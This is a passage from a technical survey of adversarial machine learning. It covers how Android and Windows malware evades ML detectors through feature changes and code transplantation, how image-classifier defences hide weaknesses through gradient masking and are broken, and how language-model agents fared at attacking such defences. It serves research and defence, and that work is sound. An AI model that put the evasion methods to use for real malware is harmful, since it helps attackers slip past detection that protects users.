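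Here $f(x_i)$ is the score of training app $i$, $y_i$ is +1 for malware and −1 for a legitimate app, and $C$ sets the penalty for errors. The limits force training to spread the evidence over many features, so evasion takes more changes, as it does with spam filters. An attacker who changes $K$ features can lower the score by at most $K$ times the largest absolute weight. That weight averaged about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. Malware with a score of 4 might therefore get past the SVM after 2 changes, but would need at least 9 to get past Sec-SVM.

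Demontis and colleagues used a security evaluation to choose the limits. For each candidate pair of limits, they simulated attacks of increasing strength on apps held out of training, and weighed the average detection rate under attack against the detection rate without an attack.

### Five levels of knowledge

The main evaluation used five attackers, each at least as well informed as the one before:

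- The first submits unaltered malware.
- The second knows nothing about Drebin but runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code to protect it from copying.
- The mimicry attacker knows the features and has 30,000 other apps. This attacker estimates each weight as the share of malware with the feature minus the share of legitimate apps with it.
- The limited-knowledge attacker also knows the learning algorithm, and trains a surrogate classifier on those 30,000 apps.
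- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the real weights.

The last three attacks change the features with the largest known or estimated weights first, which is optimal against a linear classifier. In one version they can only add features, and in another they can also remove features from the code, but not from the manifest, because an app that loses a permission may stop working.

Demontis and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of legitimate apps. Without an attack, the SVM and Sec-SVM caught slightly less malware than the best detector in the comparison, which caught over 96%. DexGuard never pushed detection below 90%. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, the SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after 2 changed features, and Sec-SVM's after 15. The mimicry attack needed more changes, but eventually gave malware almost the same features as legitimate apps. No learning algorithm could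 then separate the two reliably, so the weakness lies in the choice of features.

These figures come from feature lists, and Demontis and colleagues did not build the corresponding apps. They argued that an attacker who had to change many features might break the malware. The argument looked especially strong for Sec-SVM, because the attack on it mostly removed features. Hiding a call to a system function usually means encrypting it, which can add other suspicious calls, and a single mistake can make Android close the app.

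### What a real app must satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, examined how to turn an altered feature list into an app. An attacker can use the gradient to change an image's pixels directly, but can't do the same with an app through Drebin's features, because many different apps share one feature list and some lists match no app. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. They require anyone who designs an attack on real objects to state four constraints.

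The first constraint is the set of transformations available to the attacker, who may, for example, be able to add code but not delete it. The second is preserved semantics, meaning that the altered app must still do what the original did. No program can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat semantics as preserved if both versions pass a set of tests.

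The third constraint is plausibility. An analyst who inspects the app should believe it is an ordinary one, and checking this usually takes human judgement. The fourth is robustness to preprocessing, meaning that the changes must survive any clean-up before classification. Demontis and colleagues suggested adding a network address inside a function that the app never calls, but a detector's designer can defeat this by reading only code that the app can reach. Pierazzi and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier attack that added permissions to the manifest, since the designer can discard permissions that the app doesn't use.

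### Side-effect features and transplanted code

To satisfy the constraints, Pierazzi and colleagues used automated software transplantation. Their program copies self-contained pieces of code from legitimate apps into malware. The added code looks plausible because it comes from real apps, and the malware keeps all of its own code.

A transplanted piece rarely adds just the one feature the attacker wants. A piece that contains a useful network address may also contain system calls and need a permission. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned additions side-effect features. If the original app has features $x$ and the attacker wants the change $\delta$, the working app has

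$$x' = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. Suppose the address has a weight of −1.0, but the code around it adds one feature with a weight of +0.4 and another with −0.2. The score then falls by 0.8 instead of 1.0. Side effects can also help the attacker, so the useful quantity is the total effect of each piece of code.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded Drebin and Sec-SVM, and took a few minutes on average to produce an app. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the attack found an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations that Pierazzi and colleagues studied.

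Bounded weights therefore protect much less than expected from the figure of 15 features. Sec-SVM forces an attacker to change more features, but transplantation makes the extra changes easy. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that a cap on the number of changed features is less relevant to attacks on real apps. Because the attack only adds code, the difficulty of removing features did not protect Sec-SVM either.

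### How the estimates age

Demontis and colleagues drew their training and test apps at random from one collection, so the test apps were no newer than the training apps. Later studies use Hypercube, a dataset of 224,965 Google Play apps uploaded from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained Drebin's SVM on one year of these apps and tested it on later ones, without simulating any attacks. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 81.7 in the first month and averaged 25.8 over three years. The corresponding scores for Sec-SVM were 78.7 and 24.7.

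Evasion also becomes easier as a detector ages. McFadden and colleagues built an attacker that sees only whether a detector flags an app and can submit each sample up to 20 times. Across seven detectors, it evaded detection with 70% of malware from the same year as the training data, 79% from the following year, 89% from two years later and 95% from three years later. These percentages count only malware that the detectors caught before the attack, so they understate the detectors' total decline.

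Operators retrain detectors to slow this decline, but an attacker's apps can then enter the training data. To simulate this, Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with labels for the 400 new apps that each detector classified with the least confidence. They reported results for the 30 months from July 2022. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could transplant up to 100 pieces of code into each app.

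When the attacked apps stayed out of retraining, the attacker got every previously detected malware sample past both Drebin and Sec-SVM. In a second test, attacked apps replaced the originals in the stream that the analysts labelled. Drebin still missed every attacked sample, and its F1 score fell from 30.5 to 0. The evasion rate against Sec-SVM dropped to 86%, with an F1 score of 5.5. In a third test, the attacker kept adding code until an app looked too harmless to be selected for labelling, and the evasion rate against Sec-SVM rose to 90%.

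Both 2026 studies avoided building and running every app by calculating the effect of each piece of transplanted code in advance and applying it to the feature lists. Herzog and colleagues describe adding 100 pieces as a high-dose stress test. An analyst might notice that much foreign code, so the 100% figure may be too pessimistic. However, a much weaker attacker, who added randomly chosen pieces without knowing the features, still evaded the ordinary detectors in the study 62% of the time on average.

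### Training against one attacker and meeting another

Designers can also retrain detectors on simulated attacks, as Tong and colleagues did for PDF detectors. McFadden and colleagues compared two attackers as sources of training examples. The greedy attacker, based on the method of Pierazzi and colleagues, always adds the piece of code that lowers the detector's score most. The learning attacker, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning: it tries many sequences of changes and receives rewards for those that work. In this comparison, both attackers had full access to the detector.

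The training alternated between attack and retraining for 15 rounds. The table shows how much malware then got past some of the seven detectors.

| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by greedy method | Trained on greedy method, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on greedy method, attacked by greedy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
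| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| HCC, a neural network | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| Mean of all seven | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training on REPLICANT also protected detectors against the greedy attacker, which had not been used in their training, although HCC still missed half of the malware that the greedy attacker disguised. Training on the greedy attacker did not protect against REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues attribute this difference to the variety of disguises REPLICANT produces as it learns, whereas the greedy method follows the same path every time and uses only a few pieces of code. This lack of variety probably also explains why greedy training failed to protect the SVM even from the greedy attacker. Retraining would make the few features the attack had used less useful to the attacker, and the attack could then move on to others.

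In the first month, the protection lowered the F1 score on unattacked apps from 81.7 to 73.7 for the SVM and from 78.7 to 60.8 for Sec-SVM. Over three years, the protected SVM scored about the same as the unprotected one, while the protected Sec-SVM scored higher than its unprotected version, at 32.2 compared with 24.7.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, reached a less hopeful result on Windows malware. Their detector, AdvDA, turns each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. To cope with change over time, it learns to represent old and new programs similarly. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024, updated it monthly with 500 newly labelled programs, and tested it on the following month's programs.

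The evaluation used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the gradient to change every pixel of the image slightly, within a fixed limit per pixel. MalGuise alters the program itself, rerouting function calls through added code that has no effect on what the program does. It uses the detector's scores to choose which calls to reroute. Without a defence, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise 13% of the time.

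Training on PGD images cut PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2%, but did not consistently protect against MalGuise. Training on MalGuise programs cut MalGuise's success rate to 5.1%, but PGD still succeeded every time. At a threshold with 2% false positives, the best detectors trained on changes of up to 2/255 of the pixel range missed an average of 70% of malware when the same attack could make changes of up to 8/255.

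The MalGuise failure matters more than the PGD failure. A PGD image need not correspond to any program, so PGD's perfect record is weak evidence of what a malware author could do. MalGuise produces programs designed to keep working, so a designer who relied on the 3.2% figure would be badly misled. The 13% for MalGuise may be too low, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, and such malware tends to be the easiest to recognise.

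### Why one defence carried over and the other did not

In the Android study, both attackers chose from the same stock of transplantable code, so they searched the same set $B(x)$ of allowed changes (from the earlier definition of worst-case error) by different methods. Training a detector on varied examples from that set can protect it against another method of searching the set. PGD and MalGuise search different sets. PGD makes small changes everywhere in the image, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places, so training on examples from one gives the detector little protection against the other.

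A further experiment by McFadden and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained detectors against attackers who had half of the transplantable code, then gradually gave them the rest. REPLICANT's success against the detectors trained on its own disguises rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. Resistance to an unseen attacker therefore depended on that attacker using familiar code. In practice, a malware author can take code from any legitimate app, so the designer's collection of code will always be incomplete.

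Monthly updates can also undo the protection. With ordinary updates, the share of malware that evaded the hardened detectors rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When McFadden and colleagues added newly simulated attacks to each update, that share stayed at 0.6%, and the average F1 score was 49.0, compared with 49.8 for ordinary updates of unhardened detectors. But the attacker in this test kept the strategy it had learned at the start, so the 0.6% probably underestimates evasion by attackers who keep learning.

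All of these tests treat the detector as if it worked alone. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) attacked a pipeline that combined signatures, static analysis and observation of running programs. They found weaknesses that tests of single detectors had missed.

### Detectors that added content cannot fool

Transplantation works because features typical of legitimate apps lower the score. A monotone detector rules this out. Adding features can leave its score unchanged or raise it, but never lower it. If $S$ is the set of features in an app and $o$ is anything the attacker adds, then

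$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S)$$

A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. The disadvantage is that no feature can count as evidence that an app is legitimate. If a legitimate app has every feature of some malware plus others, a monotone detector must score the app at least as high as the malware. The detector must therefore flag both or miss the malware.

Herzog and colleagues designed a detector called MalSets to reduce this cost. A neural network converts the text of each feature string $s$ into 200 numbers, $\phi_1(s)$ to $\phi_{200}(s)$, none of them negative. For each position $j$, MalSets keeps only the largest value found in the app, and adds up the results with non-negative weights:

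$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad f(S) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S) + b, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Adding strings can't lower a maximum, so neither any $r_j$ nor the score can fall. MalSets can also process strings that did not exist when it was trained, because it works from their text. This matters in Android, where 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year.

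The table compares F1 scores for ordinary detectors and their monotone versions, with monthly updates and no attack.

| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network on Drebin's features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

None of the five simulated attacks got a detected sample past any of the monotone versions. But constraining only part of a detector isn't enough. When Herzog and colleagues required non-negative weights in just the last layer of the neural network, the fully informed attacker still succeeded every time.

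The guarantee holds however much content the attacker adds, even if the attacker knows the whole detector. It applies when the detector already flags the original malware, the threshold stays the same, and the feature extractor can still find every feature of the original.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who removes or hides features of the malware, for instance by encrypting a network address. Herzog and colleagues leave this open, but the earlier attack on Sec-SVM, which mostly removed features, suggests that it matters. Removing any feature can lower a monotone score, so the inequality does not support their claim that monotonicity also protects against the removal of benign features. The guarantee also does not help with malware that the detector misses without an attack, and MalSets, with an F1 score of 38.4, makes many errors.

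The guarantee also does not cover poisoning, and the retraining tests do not show whether MalSets resists it. MalSets had exactly the same scores whether or not attacked samples entered its monthly updates, probably because the simulated attacker adds code only when doing so lowers the detector's score for the app. Adding code never lowers a monotone detector's score, so the attacker would have left every app unchanged. A different attacker could put features typical of malware into harmless apps, so that the detector learns to treat those features as harmless. Herzog and colleagues mention this danger but did not test it.

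The choice between MalSets and the ordinary version of its design depends partly on how much malware will be disguised. MalSets scored 38.4 in every case. The ordinary version scored 48.1 without an attack, 36.7 when the attacker disguised all malware and the disguised samples entered retraining, and 30.3 when the attacker also avoided selection for labelling. Linear interpolation between these scores gives a rough break-even point of about 85% disguised malware for the first attacker and 55% for the second. Below those levels, the ordinary version would do better overall, even though it lacks the guarantee and an attacker could sometimes evade it.

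## Image classifiers whose defences passed weak tests

Anyone who can submit an image file to a classifier can set every feature, because the classifier reads pixel values directly, whereas a malware author has to turn altered features into a working program. Researchers also state the limit on how much an attacker may change an image as an exact number, so the main uncertainty about robustness within that limit is how well the test searched for attacks. In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 published defences and detectors and found stronger attacks than those in the original tests for 30 of them.

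### Small changes to every pixel

Most of these tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images (32 × 32 pixels) of ten kinds of object. Others use MNIST (handwritten digits) or ImageNet (larger photographs). In the standard setting, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered image looks the same to a person. An altered image that the classifier gets wrong is called an adversarial example.

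Real attackers don't have to respect such a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the setting highly limited, but argue that a classifier that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic ones. Their argument is reasonable when the attacker can submit any image file, but less so for malware detectors that process programs as images.

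The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Li and colleagues also used against their Windows malware detector. It needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The standard choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats one step many times. For a limit on each pixel value, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the step as

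$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct class and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value. The set $B$ contains the images within the budget, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit. The table shows one step for three pixel values, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$.

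| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Before this step | 107 | 145 | 200 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.03 | −0.40 | −0.001 |
| After adding or subtracting 2 | 109 | 143 | 198 |
| After projection | 108 | 143 | 198 |

The first value may not exceed 108, so the projection cuts it back to 108. The third value moves as far as the second, although it matters much less. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and their many small effects add up to a wrong answer.

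### How a defence can spoil the search

PGD works only if the gradient shows which way the loss rises over a useful distance. In the earlier example of neural networks for PDF files, the scores were nearly flat, so the search stopped early. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but the attack can't find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause it.

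A defence can pass a weak test because it includes a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classification. Changing 143 to 144 has no effect, because both become 140, so the gradient is zero. At 145 the rounded value jumps to 150 and the gradient is undefined. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 can still make that jump, but projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on the gradient, which gives it no information about whether the jump would help.

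The remedy is to replace the rounding with a smooth stand-in, but only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence applies a function $g$ that leaves an image roughly unchanged, the attacker can treat $g$ as if it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

In the example, the attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to change the unrounded image. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

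Randomness causes a different problem. A defence may resize the image by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network, so the gradient changes every time. Suppose that the gradient for one pixel value is +1 in 60% of cases and −1 in the other 40%. A step based on a single draw goes the wrong way 40% of the time. The average of 40 draws has the wrong sign only about 7% of the time. Averaging in this way is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are separate draws of the random choices, the attack follows the average

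$$\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \dots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

One ImageNet defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizing and border combinations, and the classifier still got 32.8% of the images right. They considered an attack over many more combinations computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out by drawing new combinations at random as the attack ran. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an image as misclassified only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

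Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. The overall gradient is a product of one factor per round, and fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to less than $10^{-15}$. PixelDefend, which repaired images with a generative model before classifying them, had this property, and its designers thought that attacking the whole system would be impractical. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the repair did nothing, and reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. For other defences of this kind, an attacker can search only images that the repair would leave unchanged, so that the gradient does not have to pass through the repair.

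### Thermometer encoding, from first test to failure

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018. They started from the theory that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, which lets many tiny changes add up. Their defence replaces each pixel value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of $l$ zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k = 1 \text{ if } x > k/l, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

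With ten levels, 0.61 becomes 1111110000. Lowering it to 0.59 switches off the sixth entry, and lowering it to 0.605 changes nothing.

Ordinary PGD can't pass through such a code, so Buckman and colleagues made a serious attempt at an adaptive attack designed for it. Against this attack, the encoded classifier kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. They also tried adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels, much as designers retrain malware detectors on simulated attacks. The encoded classifier kept 80% accuracy when trained on images from their special attack. Adversarial training without the encoding gives a little under 50%, so this looked like a large advance.

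One of the original results should have raised doubts. Adversarial examples made for a different classifier, which had adversarial training but no encoding, lowered the encoded classifier's accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows everything about the encoded classifier could submit the same images, so its worst-case accuracy could be no higher than 67%. The special attack had missed adversarial examples that an attacker could find without examining the defence.

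Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard thresholds with a ramp when computing the gradient:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For a pixel value of 0.61, the ramp gives 0.51, 0.41, 0.31, 0.21, 0.11, 0.01 and then four zeros. Rounding these values up gives the original code. The paper has them rounded down, presumably by mistake, since that would make every entry zero. The first six entries now rise and fall with the pixel value, so the attacker can add up their effects on the loss to find which way to change the pixel. The classifier still receives the real code. The attack was many times less effective when it also fed the ramp values to the classifier.

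Without adversarial training, the encoded classifier's accuracy fell to 1% at half the original budget and to 0% at the full budget. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training without the encoding, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust. They attribute this to training on a weak attack, which did not prepare the classifier for a stronger one. The Android detectors trained on the greedy attacker failed in a similar way.

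### From no adaptive tests to inadequate ones

In 2017, hardly any designers of image defences tested them with adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector was there. Against attackers with full knowledge of the detector, five gave no protection, three gave slight protection, and two helped only on simple images.

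One of the methods trained a second neural network to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. On MNIST it was 98% accurate at detecting attacks whose author ignored it. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". The score of the extra class was

$$(Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

where $Z_D$ is the detector's score, positive for a suspected attack, and $Z_F$ holds the original classifier's scores for the ordinary classes. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and the detector's score is 0.3, the extra class scores 13 and wins. If the detector's score is −0.3, the extra class scores 7 and loses. An ordinary attack that steers the merged classifier towards a chosen wrong class therefore fools both networks.

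This attack always succeeded, but it could change an image by any amount, so the size of the changes is more informative than the success rate. The average change, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it. On CIFAR-10, which the detector's designers had not claimed to cover, the increase was less than 5%.

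By 2018, about a third of new defences came with an adaptive test. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the defences there that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, although one was proposed only as a way to detect attacks. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

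By 2020 nearly all new defences had undergone an adaptive test, but Tramèr and colleagues still found better attacks on all thirteen they examined. They chose the thirteen to cover a range of ideas, so their result does not estimate the field's overall failure rate. But they reported every defence they selected, and the designers of twelve confirmed the findings. The table gives accuracy under attack for some of the defences from 2018 and 2020.

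| Defence | Original test | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Image transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders (ImageNet) | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 44% |
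| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

Attacks may change each pixel value by up to 0.031, except against ensemble diversity, where the limit is 0.01, and the image transformations, where change is measured differently. Several of the last few defences kept substantial accuracy, but adversarial training probably accounts for most of it. For example, mixup inference averages the classifier's answers over mixtures of the image with other images, but the underlying classifier had already been adversarially trained and kept 42.5% accuracy without mixup inference.

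Many of the original adaptive attacks failed for ordinary reasons. Ensemble diversity combines several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, which does not interfere with the gradient. Its designers had run PGD for only 10 steps of $\epsilon/10$ each. In 10 steps, an attack that starts at the original image can just reach the edge of the perturbation budget, but one that starts at a random point often can't reach the opposite edge. This may explain why their PGD, which started at a random point, did worse than a version that started at the original image. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack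 reduced it to zero.

Asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses one detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score, failed a subtler test. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' attack only tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, raising both by 3 achieves that aim but leaves the answer unchanged. The new attack chose one wrong class at a time and tried to raise its score above all the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, at a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary images.

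### Checks for a weak attack

Designers can find many of these mistakes themselves. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist based on evaluations that had gone wrong. Many of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should in principle do at least as much damage as the other. If it does less, its search has missed inputs that fool the classifier.

- Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. At a budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The designers of the error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget on ten classes. They took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, when its failure to reach zero was evidence for it. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to unstable logarithms in the code.
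- Compare white-box attacks with black-box ones. The white-box attacks should do more damage, which they did not for thermometer encoding. At least one of the black-box attacks should work without gradients.
- Compare PGD with a single step along the gradient. If one step does more damage than many, the longer search is getting stuck.
- Double the number of steps. If accuracy falls further, the attack had not finished. This check would have caught the problem with ensemble diversity.
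- Try random noise, with at least 10,000 samples per image. It should find almost nothing that PGD misses. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a defence built from generative models, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%. The defence turned out to be so random that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any one attempt.
- Switch off the randomness in a random defence. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

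Carlini and colleagues also recommend counting results image by image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 41 to 80. Accuracy is 50% under the first and 60% under the second, but an attacker who can use both leaves only 20 images correctly classified. Reporting the lower of the two accuracies would overstate robust accuracy by 30 points.

Attacks made on a surrogate classifier are a useful check for spoiled gradients because they don't need the defended classifier's gradient, but withstanding them is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All had used them as their strongest black-box test. Their defence keeps only the largest signals in each layer, which makes the loss jump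 after tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image and brought accuracy close to zero.

If an evaluation fails one of these checks, a better attack probably exists, but passing them all rules out only these familiar ways for the search to fail. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences don't meet them all. The attack on asymmetrical adversarial training could have passed the checks on steps and random starts even though it optimised the wrong objective, since more steps would only have optimised that objective further.

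Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence is not enough to test a new one. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The evaluator has to work out why the new defence might resist attack and then design an attack based on the answer.

Even then, the result remains a judgement. Tramèr and colleagues believe that their figure of 37% accuracy for asymmetrical adversarial training is close to the truth because the defence is simple, nothing in it should distort the gradient, their attack is also simple, and doubling the steps and adding random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. These are good reasons, but the defence's designers could have given some of them for their own figure of 55%.

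### Whether AI agents can do the work

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could do it comprehensively. AutoAttack, a fixed set of automated attacks, had only partly broken two defences that their own attacks broke completely. Unlike AutoAttack, a language model could read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this.

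Carlini and colleagues' benchmark has 51 defences taken from published research code and another 24 from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse. Each agent tested receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It breaks a defence if accuracy falls below half its value on the original images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so they built an agent that works through four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 research defences each model got through.

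| Stage | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Attack with one step | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Attack with many steps | 11 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The best model broke 11 of the 51 research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course-exercise versions but only 6 of the research defences, although the paper elsewhere gives the research figure as 9. A designer who judged such an agent by the course exercises would greatly overestimate its performance on real code.

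Most failures happened before the attack itself began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the defences to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Other failures came from unusable gradients, which had also misled the defences' human designers. In one case the agent replaced an undefined gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which gives the attack no useful direction. When a gradient existed but was uninformative, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it the published paper that described a successful attack on the defence didn't help significantly.

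These results probably understate what agents can do now, because they only cover models available by March 2025. Carlini and colleagues note that scores on a leading software engineering benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Better programming should remove many of the early failures, but it is less clear how much it would help with misleading gradients. Even a perfect agent might score below 51, because an adversarially trained classifier can keep more than half of its original accuracy under attack.

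The agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a designer can easily afford to run it before release. If the agent breaks the defence, it has found a real weakness, which the designer can confirm by checking the altered images directly. If it fails, the designer needs to find out how far it got, because an agent that never got the code to run has not tested the defence.

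## CIFAR-10 models measured by standard attacks and by proof

If every attack on a classifier fails, a better attack may still exist. For image classifiers, designers can also work from the other direction and prove, one image at a time, that no change within the attack budget alters a correct answer. Robust accuracy then lies between two figures that they can measure, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, set out for their own networks:

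$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the best attack found}$$

Suppose that, out of 100 images, a classifier misclassifies 40, with or without an attack, and a proof shows that no allowed attack can make it misclassify another 45. The remaining 15 are unresolved, so robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. Better attacks can narrow this range from above and better proofs from below.

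### One classifier and one budget

The two figures bracket the true value only if they concern the same classifier and the same budget. Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a limit $L$ on how fast the class scores can change. With $L = 4$, for example, moving an image by 0.1 changes the list of scores by at most 0.4. They measured the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They attacked the networks with a budget of 0.5 but certified them for a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, following the separate customs of research on attacks and on proofs.

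| Limit $L$ | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.5 | Certified accuracy, budget 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

In the first three rows, certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack. This would be impossible at a single budget, but the attacker could move each image about 3.5 times as far as the proof covers. For the network in the last row, accuracy under attack at 0.14 should be at least 32.8%, because any altered image within 0.14 is also within 0.5. The bracket for that network at 0.14 is therefore at least 32 points wide.

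The type of distance also affects what a test or proof covers. The best-known CIFAR-10 tests allow a change of up to 8/255 in every pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values by that much moves the image a straight-line distance of 1.74, so a proof for a distance of 0.5 does not cover it. An attacker limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5 could still change a single value by 127 on the 0–255 scale, where the per-pixel limit is 8.

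### The four attacks in AutoAttack

For the upper figure, most researchers now start with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each classifier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it after finding that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines often tested their defences badly. The four attacks are:

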